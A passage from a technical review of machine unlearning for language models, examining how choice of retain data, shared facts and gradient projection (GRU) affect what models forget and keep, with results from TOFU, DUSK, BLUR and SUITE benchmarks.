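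The measure captures spelling better than grammar. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" have a similarity of about 0.89, although one asks for a date and the other for a place. "In which year was X born?" asks for nearly the same fact as the first question. Their similarity is only about 0.6, which puts the pair in neither group.

Chang and Lee tuned four methods to forgetting scores between 0.65 and 0.75, compared with 0.30 for the original model. They measured utility as the average of word overlap, similarity of meaning, the probability of the correct answer and factual agreement. They repeated the comparison on TOFU with Llama 2 7B, using 40 forget questions and two neighbour sets of 34. The table shows the percentage of utility each method lost without retain data, calculated from their scores.

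| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording | TOFU, other authors | TOFU, similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| Template answers | 72 | 74 | 77 | 71 | 64 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 | 55 | 42 |

For the real people, similarly worded questions lost 4 to 10 points more than the average of the other two sets. Similar wording therefore adds to the damage but explains only a small part of it, since the other questions also lost at least 42 percent. Links between people and a shared profession had about the same effect.

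The TOFU results provide no evidence for this effect. Chang and Lee write that scores fell more on similarly worded questions there too, but in their table, scores on these questions fell less with three methods and by about the same amount with NPO. Each set has 34 questions, so chance may account for some of the difference.

They also tested whether the subject matters when the wording stays the same, comparing people with companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. With gradient ascent, utility fell by 51 percent for people and by 79 to 84 percent for the other subjects, although all the forget questions were about people. The table behind this result probably contains errors, because it lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO on all four other subjects. It also lists DPO's utility on people as 0.721, which is the same as DPO's forgetting score and far above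 the 0.135 in another table.

### Is it the wording or the kind of answer?

To check whether the effect depended on the exact wording, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question. They kept only the questions for which the original model could answer all three paraphrases. Utility still fell 2 to 9 points more on questions derived from the similarly worded set, depending on the method.

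Chang and Lee take this as further support for the role of sentence structure. But a paraphrased question about a birth date still asks for a birth date, so the test changes the wording but not the form of the answer. The remaining gap may come from the kind of fact or the form of the answer. Separating these from the effect of sentence structure would require similarly worded questions with different kinds of answers, such as "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?", and differently worded questions with the same kind of answer.

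Chang and Lee also ran gradient ascent on one group of similarly worded questions and tracked the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the gradient for each of several other questions. The norm rose faster for similarly worded questions than for differently worded ones.

This result fits the shared-gradient explanation but doesn't test it directly. The norm measures how sensitive a question's loss is to changes in the parameters, not whether the forget step moves them in a direction that raises that loss. For example, the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a norm of 10, but their inner product is zero. A question's gradient also tends to grow when the model starts getting the answer wrong, so a rising norm may result from the damage. Inner products between forget and retain gradients would be better evidence.

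### Which retain data protects best

Chang and Lee then used each neighbour set in turn as retain data and measured the effect on all three sets. They combined the four forget methods with either cross-entropy or KL divergence on the retain questions and again aimed for a forgetting score between 0.65 and 0.75. The table gives the percentage of original utility that remained, averaged over the four methods.

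| Retain loss | Retain data used | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42 | 43 | 34 |
| Cross-entropy | Same profession | 43 | 45 | 38 |
| Cross-entropy | Linked people | 50 | 50 | 39 |
| Cross-entropy | Similar wording | 46 | 50 | 53 |
| KL divergence | Same profession | 41 | 38 | 36 |
| KL divergence | Linked people | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| KL divergence | Similar wording | 46 | 46 | 42 |

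Training on similarly worded questions preserved more utility on questions of that kind than the other two choices of retain data. Chang and Lee report an average advantage of 14.7 points with cross-entropy and 7.35 points with KL divergence. Similarly worded retain data also did well on the other two question sets. Retain data about linked people did clearly better only on questions about linked people, and only with cross-entropy.

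The questions most like the forget set protected the most utility at about the same level of forgetting, which counts against rejecting retain data in general. If similar responses made retain data harmful, these questions should have been the worst choice, because they interfere with forgetting the most. The developer's choice of retain data therefore matters at least as much as the decision to use it.

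The average hides large differences between methods. With cross-entropy, similarly worded retain data did about 35 points better than the other two choices under gradient ascent, but about 2 points worse under NPO. Chang and Lee also used the same three sets for training and testing, so the model may have been trained on some of the test questions. That can't fully explain the results, because training on questions about people in the same profession preserved less utility on that same set than training on similarly worded questions did.

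Some of the results for gradient ascent fit FLAT's claim better. Without retain data, utility on similarly worded questions was 0.375. With cross-entropy as the retain loss, it fell to 0.239 when the retain data covered people in the same profession and to 0.287 when it covered linked people, but rose to 0.535 when the retain data was similarly worded. The retain loss may have slowed forgetting, so that reaching the target required stronger unlearning, which damaged the questions that the retain data didn't protect. Badly chosen retain data can therefore reduce utility, at least with gradient ascent.

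Researchers had already argued for close neighbours for other reasons. *Opt-Out* (2024) proposes retain data about people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it, because general text may not teach the model to separate a person from related facts. Chang and Lee's cross-entropy results partly support this, since linked people gave better protection than people in the same profession. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) has since adopted similarly worded questions as a third kind of neighbour, alongside directly and indirectly related people.

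Using close neighbours as retain data can have only a small benefit. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compares a purpose-built neighbour set with general Wikipedia text as retain data. With gradient ascent, the neighbour set raised the score on neighbouring questions from 0.564 to 0.584 when using cross-entropy, and from 0.603 to 0.616 when using KL divergence. Scores on the forget set barely differed.

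Retain data probably works best when it shares the wording and answer form of the forget set but not its facts. This may explain the apparent conflict between these results and the WMDP tests, in which general Wikipedia text worked better than harmless biology and computing texts. A harmless biology text may teach part of the knowledge that the developer wants to remove, whereas Mandela's birth date has the same form as Rowling's but doesn't reveal it. The section "When the same knowledge belongs to both sets" covers facts that inevitably appear in both.

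### Separating unwanted words from general ones

Similar answers also share words that don't need to be forgotten. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the forget answer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." The private information is the place, but an ordinary forget loss also makes "was born in" less likely, which the model needs for answers about other authors. The paper's method, Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), divides each forget answer into unwanted words and general words and applies the forget loss only to the unwanted ones.

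One way to divide the words is to have ChatGPT pick out the unwanted ones. Another is to hide one word at a time and have DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, predict it. Words it predicts correctly count as general, because they can be inferred from context. Of the two methods tested, using ChatGPT led to a better balance between forgetting and utility.

Leaving the general words out of the forget loss helped only a little by itself. When Zhou and colleagues used NPO to unlearn 5 percent of the fictitious authors in TOFU, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74 percent, to about 0.20. The prediction loss on the general words rose even though the forget loss excluded them, presumably because the unwanted and general words depend on the same parameters.

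They therefore added a preservation loss, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the general words $\bar y$ in the forget answers:

$$L_{\text{PL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(\bar y\mid x)\big]$$

With this loss, the general words stayed likely and utility fell much more slowly, while forget quality remained comparable. The loss works like a retain loss but uses data from the forget set, so it needs no separate retain data.

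The last part of the method changes how the forget loss makes a token less likely. A model gives every token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose an unwanted token has a probability of 0.9 and its two alternatives have 0.08 and 0.02. Lowering the log probability of the unwanted token changes the three raw scores in the proportions −0.1, +0.08 and +0.02, so the alternatives' scores rise by as much in total as the unwanted token's score falls. Zhou and colleagues argue that this distorts the model's other predictions.

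Their logit preference loss pushes down only the raw score $z$ of each unwanted token, measured against its score in the frozen original model:

$$L_{\text{LPL}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\hat y|}\big(z_i^{\theta_0}-z_i^{\theta}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

$\hat y$ stands for the unwanted words. As with NPO, the push weakens as the gap from the frozen model grows. Other scores can still change through shared parameters, but Zhou and colleagues found that, on both forget and retain questions, the full method kept predictions closer to the original model's than NPO with the preservation loss did.

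On TOFU, the full method reportedly preserved more than 85 percent of utility when forgetting 1 or 5 percent of the fictional authors, and 70 percent when forgetting 10 percent. It also had the highest forget quality among the methods compared on the 10 percent split. As in the original NPO tests, these results come from the epoch with the best forget quality, so they may overstate what a developer would get in practice.

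TIF still needed retain data on MUSE's longer texts. Without a retain loss, the score on questions about retained text fell to zero for both the news articles and the Harry Potter books. Adding a cross-entropy retain loss raised it to 43.7 on the news and 42.1 on the books, compared with 54.6 and 69.4 before unlearning. But with this loss, the model still scored 54.7 on questions about the forgotten news, far above the retrained model's 31.7. Only the DistilBERT division was practical here, because the books were too long for ChatGPT to process whole.

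### Refusals that spread to retain questions

Template answers make forget and retain answers overlap completely. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to a question about Rowling's birth also makes it more likely to give that answer to a question about Mandela's. The questions are similar and the new answer is identical, so the gradients of the two refusals align closely.

Yuan and colleagues observed this when they unlearned 5 percent of the fictitious authors in TOFU, using template answers and a cross-entropy retain loss. Word overlap with the correct answers fell almost as fast on the retain questions as on the forget questions, because the model refused most of both. Yet the probability it assigned to the original answers barely changed.

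Both results are possible because the probability measure averages over the tokens of the correct answer. Suppose a 20-token answer gives each token a probability of 0.95, and unlearning lowers only the first to 0.3. The average is still about 0.92. But if "I" now has a probability of 0.6 as the first token, the model will usually begin a refusal. Ordinary retain losses preserve the original answer but don't directly penalize the refusal template, so they can fail to prevent a small change at the start of the answer.

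Yuan and colleagues therefore propose an answer-preservation loss, which keeps the correct retain answer $y$ more likely than a template answer $y'$ to the same question:

$$L_{\text{AP}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient lowers the template's probability and raises the correct answer's, with the weight

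$$W_{\text{AP}}=\frac{1}{1+\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.007 when the correct answer's log probability is 50 higher than the template's, 0.27 when it is 10 higher, and 0.5 when the two are equal. The protection therefore increases as the model gets closer to refusing. The loss needs retain data but no frozen model.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by making Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people. They used questions about 20 other people as retain data and measured utility on a further 20. Utility was 0.61 before unlearning. Training on template answers with cross-entropy lowered it to 0.00, while the answer-preservation loss left it at 0.53. Forgetting was almost equal, at 0.821 and 0.824, so the two utility scores can be compared fairly. This utility score is also a harmonic mean, so one component near zero can bring it to 0.00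 even if the model keeps some of its knowledge.

The improvement was largest on questions close to the forget set. Average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell from 56.6 percent before unlearning to 49.9 percent with the answer-preservation loss and 49.3 percent with cross-entropy. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 51.1 percent to 33.6 percent with the new loss and 24.8 percent with cross-entropy.

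TriviaQA accuracy also fell under methods that don't train refusals. NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss reduced it to zero, while accuracy on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, fell only from 75.5 to 69.3 percent. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA accuracy falls so far because the test's short questions and answers have the same format as the forget set.

The answer-preservation loss still depends on having enough retain data. When Yuan and colleagues removed 10 percent of the authors in TOFU at a time, utility fell close to zero by the time 90 percent were gone. The model could still answer questions about the remaining authors, but its general knowledge declined. Yuan and colleagues prevented much of this decline by adding examples from Alpaca, an unrelated set of instructions and answers, to keep the retain data at 2,000 examples.

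## When the same knowledge belongs to both sets

A forget set and a retain set can contain the same fact. Suppose a newspaper article and an encyclopedia entry both report that a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Tokyo on a Monday (an example adapted from Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). The article also names a shopkeeper, and the entry gives the earthquake's depth. If the newspaper asks a developer to remove its article, the article is the forget set and the entry belongs to the retain set.

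A model retrained without the article could still give the magnitude, because it is also in the encyclopedia. It could not give the shopkeeper's name and would be unlikely to reproduce the article's sentences. If $K_f$ is the knowledge in the forget set and $K_r$ is the knowledge in the retain set, unlearning should remove only $K_f\setminus K_r$, the knowledge that is not in the retain set, and keep the shared knowledge, $K_f\cap K_r$.

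An ordinary forget loss covers the whole article, so it trains the model to unlearn the magnitude as well as the name. Suppose both documents stated the magnitude in an identical sentence and training used both equally often. Gradient difference would then apply a loss of $-\ell+\lambda\ell=(\lambda-1)\ell$ to that sentence. With λ at 1, the two terms cancel and the model keeps the fact, but with λ at 0.5 it unlearns the fact. When the wording differs, the terms no longer cancel exactly, and the result depends on how much the two gradients overlap.

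### DUSK

Jeung and colleagues built the DUSK benchmark to measure this. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors with 20 facts each, such as a hobby or a favourite theorem. GPT-4 then wrote profiles of them in five styles, including an interview and a list, and the researchers combined the profiles into five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, in a different style each time, and each document also covers 12 professors who appear in no other document. One document is the forget set, and the other four are the retain set.

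The forget document contains 60 profiles of its 12 unique professors, each described in all five styles, and one profile of each of the 60 shared professors. Half of its profiles are therefore about people the model should still know.

Questions about the 12 professors are like the shopkeeper's name in the earthquake example, questions about the 60 shared professors are like the magnitude, and questions about the 48 professors found only in the retain set are like the depth. The table shows the word overlap between Llama 3 8B's answers and the correct ones, and the model's average score on six general tests.

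| Model | Only in forget set | Shared | Only in retain set | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent, cross-entropy retain loss | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain loss | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
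| NPO, cross-entropy retain loss | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| NPO, KL retain loss | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

The retrained model lost almost everything unique to the forget document and kept the shared facts. The unlearned models retained much of the unique material and lost at least 24 points on the shared facts. Compared with the retrained model, every method in the table lost more points on shared facts than on facts found only in the retain set. This happened even though the retain losses also trained on the shared facts, which appear in the retain documents.

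Jeung and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch in which the score on retain-only facts fell below 70. This rule guarantees that every run in the table loses nearly 15 points or more against the retrained model, and the exact loss depends partly on how far below 70 the score fell in the last epoch. NPO seems to do worse with a retain loss than without one, but the runs with it lasted four epochs instead of three and forgot more.

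Comparing gradient ascent with and without the KL loss is fairer, because both runs lasted three epochs and produced about the same amount of forgetting. The KL loss raised the score on shared facts from 50.7 to 56.2, but most of the damage remained.

The methods removed the forget document's wording more easily than its facts. When the models continued passages from the document, ROUGE-L overlap with the original was 0.64 before unlearning and 0.35 for the retrained model, which is the ideal. Gradient ascent lowered the overlap to 0.22, well below that ideal, but the model still answered questions about the unique professors far better than the retrained model did.

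Membership inference tests also need the retrained model as a baseline. Even ideal unlearning should not make the forget document look like unseen text, because half of its profiles describe professors whom the retain documents cover too. Jeung and colleagues therefore rescale the test so that the retrained model scores 0 and the model before unlearning scores −100. RMU scored −98.6, so by this test it removed almost no trace of the document.

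### Asking both questions at once

Most benchmarks test forget questions and retain questions separately. The BLUR benchmark (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) combines them in one prompt. It is unrelated to the update method by Reisizadeh and colleagues, which is also called BLUR. In the earthquake example, the prompt would ask for the shopkeeper's name and then the earthquake's depth. A retrained model should get the depth right but not the name.

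Hu and colleagues paired questions in this way for TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and a set of questions about the Harry Potter books. They measured retained knowledge by how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappears in the unlearned model's answer. The table shows the results for the two methods with a KL retain loss.

| Benchmark | Method | Retain question alone | Joined with a forget question | Drop |
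|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent + KL | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |
| Harry Potter | NPO + KL | 0.30 | 0.14 | 53% |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent + KL | 0.29 | 0.08 | 72% |
| WMDP | NPO + KL | 0.20 | 0.03 | 84% |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent + KL | 0.26 | 0.09 | 64% |
| RWKU | NPO + KL | 0.21 | 0.06 | 72% |
| TOFU | Gradient ascent + KL | 0.59 | 0.38 | 34% |
| TOFU | NPO + KL | 0.57 | 0.36 | 37% |

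Testing forgotten and retained knowledge separately overstates success because a model can pass by producing nonsense whenever a forbidden subject comes up and answering normally otherwise. Only a test that puts both kinds of subject in the same prompt can reveal this. In one WMDP example, a model unlearned with gradient ascent and KL gave a partly correct account of Euler's theorem when asked about it alone, but its reply had nothing useful about the theorem when the prompt also contained a question about norovirus.

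The table probably exaggerates the effect, because Hu and colleagues report no overlap scores for the original model on joined prompts. That model explained Euler's theorem differently when answering the joined prompt, so its score would also have been below 1. Joining two retain questions would show how much of the drop comes from the format alone.

A second test replaces one wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forget data, leaving the question and the correct answer unchanged. After unlearning on WMDP, RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent. This drop fits how RMU works, since it scrambles the activations of text that resembles the forget data. The accuracy of gradient ascent and NPO changed by less than one point, so not every method reacts to isolated terms from the forget data.

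Hu and colleagues also trained the unlearned models on harmless text that did not contain the forgotten answers. For the model unlearned with NPO on WMDP, overlap with the original answers to forget questions rose from 0.08 to 0.26 after training on closely related text, to 0.17 after general college biology and to 0.15 after meaningless Latin filler. The closely related text may have revived some of the knowledge. But the model cannot have learned any biology from the filler, so part of the increase probably comes from the model's sentences becoming more normal again.

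### SUITE

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set defines what a model effectively forgets. The facts to remove form a short list, although the model has to fail on every way of asking about them. Nobody can list all the facts to keep, because they include everything else the model knows. If the retain data includes nothing about earlier earthquakes in Tokyo, a model that has forgotten all of them can fit the training data as well as a model that has forgotten only the article about a later one.

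The SUITE dataset (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) covers four real topics, with 25 facts to forget in each. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, one of these facts is that the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question asks for the number of seconds, and a reverse question gives the number and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question refers only to the disaster of January 1986, without naming Challenger. As in the original JensUn tests, the model has to fail on all 15 variants of each question.

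The retain questions surround the topic on several sides:

- Sixteen tiers cover subjects at increasing distance, from other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, to other shuttles, space missions and accidents.
- Questions with similar wording ask about something unrelated, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
- Questions with shared words use a term from the topic in another sense, such as the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep.
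- General knowledge questions have no connection to the topic.

Training uses only part of this material. The five most distant tiers and all indirect questions appear only in the test.

Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with a narrower training set modelled on the dataset of lesser-known historical facts from the original JensUn tests. The narrower set has only direct forget questions and retain questions about related topics. They used each set to unlearn the Challenger disaster from Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the percentage of forget facts that remained in the model after unlearning and its average accuracy on SUITE's retain questions.

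| Method | Narrow training: known, direct questions | Narrow training: known, all questions | Narrow training: retain accuracy | SUITE training: known, all questions | SUITE training: retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
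| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

After narrow training, RMU seemed to have removed nearly every fact when the test used only direct questions, but a test with all question types showed that it had removed none. NPO did almost as badly, mainly because the model could still name the shuttle from a description of what happened to it.

The narrow test also missed damage to retained knowledge. Accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44 percent before unlearning to between 0 and 16 percent with every method, with JensUn++ at 0. The word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget data, so the models were never trained to keep any facts about the shuttle. Some models even failed to identify the first letter that appears twice in the word. This is the best evidence for Peleg and colleagues' argument, because methods with very different losses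 all failed in the same way.

Training on SUITE nearly doubled gradient difference's retain accuracy and reduced how much the model still knew of the forget facts. The retain questions may not explain all of the improvements, because SUITE also adds reverse questions to the forget data. Those reverse questions probably explain most of NPO's drop from 96 to 12, since NPO's retain accuracy fell slightly. The SUITE results also come from settings tuned on the same topic, which may make them look better than they would on a new one. Each fact is worth 4 points in the forget columns.

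### What JensUn++ adds

JensUn++ keeps the Jensen-Shannon losses of JensUn but replaces its repeated "No idea" with a full refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." It also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to answer, for example after writing "73". Half the time, the refusal comes first; otherwise it follows a randomly chosen number of tokens from the old answer, with short openings more likely than long ones.

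The two losses rarely have gradients of similar size. The forget gradient is much larger early in training, and the retain gradient is larger later. JensUn++ rescales the forget loss to correct this:

$$L=\lambda_F\,\alpha\,L_F+\lambda_R\,L_R,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert g_R\rVert}{\lVert g_F\rVert+\epsilon}$$

$g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the model's raw scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $g_F$ has size 2.0 and $g_R$ has size 0.1, α is about 0.05, which shrinks the forget gradient to the size of the retain gradient. The weights λ then set the balance between them. Each training pair combines a forget question with a retain question in the same format, so the format does not predict whether the model should refuse.

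Peleg and colleagues then removed all four SUITE topics from Llama 3.2 3B one after another. The table shows averages over the topics.

| Method | Facts still known | Gibberish replies to forget questions | Retain accuracy | Accuracy on the closest retain tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.0 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 44.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38.0 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 17.3 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
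| JensUn | 14.0 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 25.3 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 38.7 |

On the Challenger topic alone, JensUn++ had only a small lead over JensUn. The lead was larger after four removals, especially in reply quality and in the closest tier. JensUn++ still lost 5.3 points in that tier, and Peleg and colleagues describe eliminating this loss as an open problem. JensUn++ also needs a detailed set of nearby retain questions for every topic, and writing them and checking them for forbidden facts takes work.

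### Forgetting what the model never learned

The person who requests unlearning usually cannot see what the model knows, so the newspaper might ask for the removal of details that the model never memorised from its article. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that trying to unlearn such details can damage other knowledge without removing anything.

They chose 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors and used 15 questions about each. The model, Llama 2 7B, learned the answers to 10 of them. The forget request covered five of these and, in one version of the experiment, also the five answers that the model had never seen. With gradient ascent, each step changes the retain loss $R$ by approximately

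$$\Delta R\approx\eta\left(\frac{n_L}{n}\langle g_L,g_R\rangle+\frac{n_N}{n}\langle g_N,g_R\rangle\right)$$

$g_L$ and $g_N$ are the average gradients of the prediction loss on the learned and never-learned answers in the request, and $g_R$ is the gradient of the retain loss. The request contains $n_L$ learned and $n_N$ never-learned answers, $n$ in total. Here $n_L/n$ and $n_N/n$ are both one half, so which group does more damage depends only on the inner products $\langle g_L,g_R\rangle$ and $\langle g_N,g_R\rangle$. Kim and colleagues measured both inner products throughout unlearning and found that $\langle g_N,g_R\rangle$ was far larger.

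They attribute this to the direction of the gradient. A never-learned answer has no specific memory to remove, so its gradient overlaps broadly with the gradient of the retained knowledge. The size of the gradient probably matters too. If the model gives a token of a learned answer a probability of 0.99, the prediction error on that token is 0.01. For a never-learned token with a probability of 0.1, the error is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Inner products combine size and direction, so they can't show how much each contributes.

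After 60 steps, the two versions of the request had these results:

| Measure | Before unlearning | Learned answers only | With never-learned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the requested learned answers | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Probability of retain answers | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Word overlap on retain questions | 0.991 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Probability of answers about real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
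| Word overlap on real authors | 0.886 | 0.776 | 0.750 |

The model forgot the learned answers almost equally in both versions, so the utility scores are comparable. Adding never-learned answers lowered the probability of retain answers by another 0.25, but lowered word overlap by only about 0.03 more, so the additional damage was much smaller in the generated text than in the answer probabilities.

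The table covers only gradient ascent without a retain loss. SimNPO gives a small weight to answers that were unlikely before unlearning, so it should cause less of this damage, but Kim and colleagues did not test SimNPO. NPO lacks this protection at the start of unlearning, when it gives every answer a weight of 1.

Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, a method that builds the forget set from the model's own knowledge. The developer prompts the model for information about a person, and GPT-4o splits the claims into single facts and writes questions about them. The method uses follow-up questions to look for missing details, then samples five answers to each question and drops facts that the model does not repeat consistently.

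CONFS was compared with two other ways of building a forget set for TOFU without the training data. One used the method from RWKU, and the other used questions and answers that a language model recalled freely.

| Forget set | Share of facts never learned | Cosine between never-learned and retain gradients | Increase in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| RWKU method | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
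| CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The cosine measures only direction, so it supports their explanation better than the inner products do. But the three sets also differ in their questions, and more than half the facts in the CONFS set were still ones the model had not learned from TOFU.

A correct forget set doesn't guarantee good retention either. Gradient ascent on TOFU's original forget questions lowered the probability of retain answers from 0.99 to 0.33, while with CONFS it fell to 0.62. Using the original questions also suppressed the forget answers somewhat more, leaving them with a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.37. The original questions share their format with the retain questions, which may also have lowered retention.

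### What the request has to settle

For the newspaper's request, the retain set would have to include the magnitude as the encyclopedia gives it, other facts about the same earthquake, and questions that use the article's words or sentence patterns for other subjects. The developer could also leave the magnitude out of the forget loss, while still training the model not to reproduce the article's sentence about it. Test questions need to differ from the training questions, and some need to mix both sets in one prompt. Before unlearning, the developer should also check that the model knows the facts in the request.

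Even a detailed retain set doesn't determine what an unlearning request means. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for their name to be removed from a model trained on an article and a local website that both give it. Retraining without the article would remove the article's influence, but the model would still learn the name from the website. If the request is to remove the name itself, every document that names the shopkeeper belongs in the forget set.

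The right reply to a forget question also depends on the definition of unlearning. Hu and colleagues point out that a model that matches the retrained one may invent an answer, while a template reply such as "I don't know" may reveal that someone removed the information. Peleg and colleagues choose refusals because some unlearned models made false and harmful claims about real people. TOFU's forget quality metric favours the retrained model's behaviour, so a model can score badly for refusing even if it no longer knows the facts.

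Some questions have no agreed answer. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should still answer whether Botox, a botulinum toxin, is a suitable treatment for migraines. They also wrote 50 questions comparing *Harry Potter* with *The Lord of the Rings* and tested them on models that had unlearned only *Harry Potter*. A language model graded the answers for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings* and gave scores below 3 out of 5 in more than 80 percent of cases. It's unclear what a good answer would be, and the original model's answers also included the claim that the One Ring is not a physical object.

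The same result can count as a success under one definition and a failure under another. When Kim and colleagues unlearned only the five answers in the request about each author, the probability of those answers fell to 0.312. The probability of the five learned answers outside the request fell only to 0.624, about as far as that of unrelated retain answers. They call this under-unlearning, because private facts about the same person remain. In SUITE, however, a model that forgets the Challenger disaster is supposed to keep other facts about the shuttle. Before choosing retain questions or comparing methods, a developer therefore has to decide which other facts about a person or event the model should keep.

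## Changing the update so that forgetting does less damage

Besides adding a retain loss with a fixed weight, developers can use retain data to limit the forgetting itself, as the methods in this section do. Most of them find the part of each forget step that would harm retained knowledge and remove that part before updating the model.

### Projecting the forget gradient

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. If their inner product is negative, a forget step raises the retain loss (see "Why similar answers blur what is forgotten and what is kept"). Gradient projection then subtracts the component of $g_f$ that lies along $g_r$:

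$$\tilde g_f=g_f-\frac{\langle g_f,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r\qquad\text{if }\langle g_f,g_r\rangle<0$$

If the inner product is zero or positive, the forget gradient stays as it is.

Suppose $g_f=(3,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,2)$. Their inner product is −2 and the squared length of $g_r$ is 4, so the component to subtract is −0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, −1). This leaves (3, 0). With a learning rate of 0.01, the original step would lower the forget loss by 0.10 and raise the retain loss by 0.02. The projected step lowers the forget loss by 0.09 and has no first-order effect on the retain loss, based on the slope at the current point.

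Subtracting (0, −1) is the same as adding half of $g_r$, so projection is a weighted sum of the two gradients, with a weight λ that changes at every step. The weight is just large enough to cancel the predicted harm, and it is zero when the gradients don't conflict.

The price is slower forgetting. If φ is the angle between the gradients, projection keeps a share $\sin^2\varphi$ of the first-order progress:

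| Angle between the gradients | Forgetting progress kept |
|---|---|
| 100° | 97% |
| 120° | 75% |
| 135° | 50% |
| 150° | 25% |
| 170° | 3% |
| 180° | 0% |

Projection therefore limits forgetting most when a retain question closely resembles a forget question. For example, gradient ascent on J. K. Rowling's birth date and ordinary training on Nelson Mandela's may have nearly opposite gradients, so protecting Mandela's date leaves little of the step that would remove Rowling's.

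Yan and colleagues' method uses projection to reduce conflict between the two gradients and adds training meant to stop forgotten knowledge from returning. It had the best retain score on MUSE's books in their comparison, but that score doesn't isolate the effect of projection.

### GRU

*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to existing forget losses. The method, Gradient Rectified Unlearning, uses the update closest to the forget gradient among those whose inner product with the retain gradient is non-negative. The formula above gives this update exactly.

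A small batch gives a noisy retain gradient, so GRU uses a running average:

$$\bar g_r^{(t)}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar g_r^{(t-1)}+\gamma\,g_r^{(t)}$$

With γ at 0.05, the average covers roughly the last 20 batches, while at 0.99, the value used for WMDP, it comes almost entirely from the latest batch. A longer average has less noise but includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. GRU also shortens any update that exceeds a length limit, τ.

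Wang and colleagues prove two results. The first is that GRU either reaches a local minimum of the forget loss or stops where the forget and retain gradients are exactly opposite. The proof assumes a small enough learning rate and a smooth forget loss with a lower bound, so it doesn't cover gradient ascent, whose loss has no lower bound. When the gradients are exactly opposite, Wang and colleagues suggest drawing another batch of forget examples. This works if the conflict is specific to one batch, but not if the forget and retain sets conflict as a whole.

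The second result compares one GRU step with one ordinary step from the same point. The retain loss is no higher after the GRU step if

$$\ell\ge L\sin^2\varphi$$

Here $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the retain loss in any direction, and ℓ is a lower limit on its curvature along the forget gradient. In the example, $\sin^2\varphi$ is 0.9, so ℓ must be at least 90 percent of $L$. This condition is hard to meet, because the loss of a large model usually curves much more in some directions than in others. It is also stricter than necessary, since a sufficiently small projected step beats an ordinary one whenever the gradients conflict. Neither result implies that the retain loss will stay near its original level over a whole run.

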